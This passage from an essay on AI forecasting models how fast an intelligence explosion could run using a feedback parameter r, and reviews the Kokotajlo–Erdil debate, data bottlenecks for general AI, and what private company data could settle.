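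Grace and colleagues asked some of their respondents about a modern version of the argument, in which AI does nearly all research and development, and the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent thought there was about an even chance that this was broadly correct. However, the median estimate of the chance that AI would be vastly better than people was only 10% within two years of AI being able to do every task, and 60% within thirty years.

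Those answers did not change between 2022 and 2023, although the predicted date for machines doing every task moved up by 13 years. Beliefs about when AI will match people are evidently separate from beliefs about what it will do next, so one can change without the other.

#### How fast the feedback runs

Later writers reduced the missing premise to a number, r. It is the number of times that software capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software capability here means how much AI work one can get from a fixed set of chips. The rest takes three steps:

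1. To double capability, total research effort so far has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before.
2. If AI supplies the research, a doubling of capability also doubles the rate at which effort arrives.
3. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

Each doubling is quicker than the one before if r is above 1, and slower if r is below 1. The table shows how much this matters when the first doubling takes six months and the number of chips stays the same.

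| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | About 9,000 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3 years 2 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 1 year 3 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as capable. The formula can't hold for ever, because at r = 1.2 it would produce infinitely many doublings within 55 months. At some point the software must approach the best that the chips allow and r must fall, but nobody knows whether that point is two doublings away or thirty.

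The values at the ends of the table come from Tom Davidson and a colleague at the research group Forethought, who in 2025 used a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a central estimate of about 1.2. That range includes both an explosion and a near standstill, so for now r is more useful for stating the disagreement than for resolving it.

The estimates are weak for several reasons. Calculating r requires a history of how fast software improved and how much research went into it. Companies have largely stopped publishing data on software improvement, and the amount of research is hard to define, since a count of researchers ignores their skill and tools. Spending on chips also rose over the same years, which allowed more experiments. If those experiments caused some of the progress that an estimate credits to researchers, the true r for extra researchers alone is lower. Every estimate also comes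 from past human research, while the argument depends on the value of r for research done by AI, at levels that no software has reached.

#### Whether chips hold it back

The second step of the derivation also leaves out the limited supply of chips for experiments. With the made-up labour exponent of 0.3 from the Anthropic example, doubling AI labour speeds up research by a factor of only 2^0.3, so each doubling of capability takes 2^(1/r − 0.3) times as long as the last. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 1.45 times as long, so progress slows down, although the same r gave an explosion without the chip limit.

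The 2023 respondents leaned the same way. They estimated how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of any one of five inputs. They thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress the most, and that less effort by researchers would have had one of the smallest effects. But suspiciously many answered 0% or 100%, so some had probably misread the question.

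People who expect an intelligence explosion can reply that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. If a new training method needs half the computing to reach a given result, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of that kind. How much this helps depends on how well small experiments predict what will work at full size, and the people who know most about that are employees of the AI companies.

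Tadepalli cites Google as evidence against a strong feedback loop. In November 2026 Google's public models were competitive with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, after being far behind six months earlier, even though Google's figures on research automation looked less dramatic than Anthropic's. If AI were already the main driver of progress, the company with the strongest internal AI should have been pulling away. He allows that Google may still be behind on models it hasn't released.

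### Kokotajlo and Erdil

In late November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who had both thought about superintelligence for years. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%. Erdil puts it at around 20%, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, though Erdil himself said 10–20% over the next three years during the conversation.

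Erdil attributes the disagreement mostly to how strongly people believe in a "software-only singularity", in which AI makes ever better use of a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data, improving by many orders of magnitude, until perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. In terms of the formula, he doubts that r stays above 1 for long enough, given the bottlenecks. He thinks it is possible, but that the evidence is too thin for high confidence.

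Kokotajlo thinks that AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. Disagreement about that acceleration alone could produce most of the gap between his forecast and Erdil's. To illustrate with invented numbers, if both men gave a 70% chance that AI research would be automated before 2029, but Kokotajlo gave a 75% chance that an explosion would follow in time and Erdil gave 25%, their totals would be 53% and 18%.

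Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed. Even 20% is a high probability for the most disruptive event in history, and both wanted governments to have a plan for it. Their forecasts for ordinary progress differ more visibly. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects that year to bring AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

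Waiting will only partly settle the disagreement. If no intelligence explosion has happened by 2029, a forecaster who gave it a 20% chance will have outscored one who gave it 50% by log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.7 bits. That is less than the invented sceptic's margin over Amodei on a single question about code.

The exchange also complicates simply deferring to insiders, because having a role at an AI company doesn't seem to predict which side someone will take. Erdil works at Google, yet he gives later dates than Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. Erdil held this view before he joined Google. The transcript of an interview he gave Patel in 2025, while starting a company to automate all work, opens with a chapter called "AGI will take another 3 decades". Paul Christiano, on the other hand, had recently joined OpenAI's board when he gave a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow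 the government within a year, if nobody slows down. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, notes that he was speaking as a private citizen.

### From AI research to everything else

Even if the explosion in AI research does happen, it might not produce Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) soon, because a system can be superb at AI research and mediocre at running a hospital. Mowshowitz expects whoever has a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to reach TED-AI quickly. The AI Futures Project's model treats the step from SAR to TED-AI as one more milestone in AI research, but Tadepalli objects that people with long timelines dispute exactly this assumption.

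Their reason is that some kinds of work produce much less usable data than others. An AI learning to do AI research can run an experiment and get a score within hours, while one learning to choose a company's strategy may wait three years for a result, and even then nobody can be sure whether the strategy or the market caused it. Kannegieter made an early form of this argument in 2024, when he pointed out that most expertise has never been written down. A master chef, for example, may be unable to explain what she does. Much of what he said models could not do is now out of date, but clever programming still cannot supply the missing records.

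Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but admits he hasn't thought about it enough to argue for it. He is more confident that METR's report, which measured how fast AI is taking over AI research, should not change the mind of someone who already accepted that pace and expected progress to stall afterwards. He seems clearly right about this.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers similar objections. He thinks advances in AI carry over from one field to another. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to translate text, and it turned out to be good at writing and generating images. Reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple programs. He also thinks AI research has targets that are easy to measure and general enough to matter, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how fast it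 masters a new video game.

One of his critics, Cindy Wu, replied that finding such a measure, and keeping models from gaming it, is most of the work. The examples here slightly support her. By Kaplan's figures, text prediction missed most of what reinforcement learning added, so a company that optimised only for text prediction would have gone wrong. But researchers noticed the problem and found other measures, and automated researchers presumably could too.

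Patel's most interesting evidence comes from a study he paid for. Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 to see which explained more of the improvement in pretraining. Better data explained more, but the data had improved mainly because machine-learning researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate it artificially. They did this without experts from other fields, such as chefs or hospital managers, and an automated researcher could do the same work. The result therefore gives the sceptics less support than it first appears to.

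This reply shows that researchers can get more out of existing text, and text from the web already covers an enormous range of subjects. The reply doesn't show that they can do without experience that nobody has recorded. Patel himself says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He takes this to mean that AI is still narrow while getting better at nearly everything, but a sceptic could cite the same sentence as support for their own view.

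Kokotajlo expects AI to stop needing so much data as research accelerates. People are a precedent, since a lawyer becomes an expert within about ten years on far less text than a language model reads. If an automated researcher discovered how to learn that efficiently, collecting the missing data would be slow but possible. Copies of a system could also share the work. A thousand copies, each spending a week in a different office, would together collect about nineteen years of experience.

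But a company that keeps its best model to itself, for safety or competitive advantage, gives up much of the experience the model would gain from working in real offices. The secrecy that may come with an SAR could therefore delay the step to TED-AI, unless the model learns well enough from simulated offices.

### What company data could settle

A company could find out how much AI speeds up its research today. Tadepalli suggests checking staff's estimates by asking what they would give up to keep their AI models. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its frontier models, and he doubts that its researchers would agree. OpenAI put a similar question to its staff. The median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing, to have frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. By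 Tadepalli's calculation, that implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times.

The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the OpenAI answer leaves out whatever GPT-5.2, itself a good model, already contributed. A company could get a better estimate by taking the newest model away from randomly chosen teams for a month and seeing how much they got done, though the teams would object.

Private records could also narrow the range for r. A company knows its headcount, its spending on experiments and the gain from each new method, month by month, which is nearly everything that outside estimates lack. It could also test the step from SAR to TED-AI on a small scale, by training a model only on programming and AI research and measuring how much it improved at negotiation or medical diagnosis. If it improved almost as much in those fields as in the ones it was trained on, the data objection would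 be much weaker.

No company has records of what r will be after the next ten doublings, or of how fast a court system will adopt a technology that doesn't exist yet. A company also can't use its data to determine what "transformative" should mean.

Private data may also fail to produce agreement because people start with such different estimates. Williams defends a default scepticism, on the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, though he disputes only the speed and scale of AI progress, not its direction. Suppose a sceptic like him starts with a 1% chance of superintelligence by 2030, and an enthusiast starts with 20%. Both then see company data that is five times as likely if superintelligence is coming by 2030 as if it isn't. If both update correctly by Bayes' theorem, the sceptic moves to about 5% and the enthusiast to about 56%, so the gap between them widens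 from 19 points to 51.
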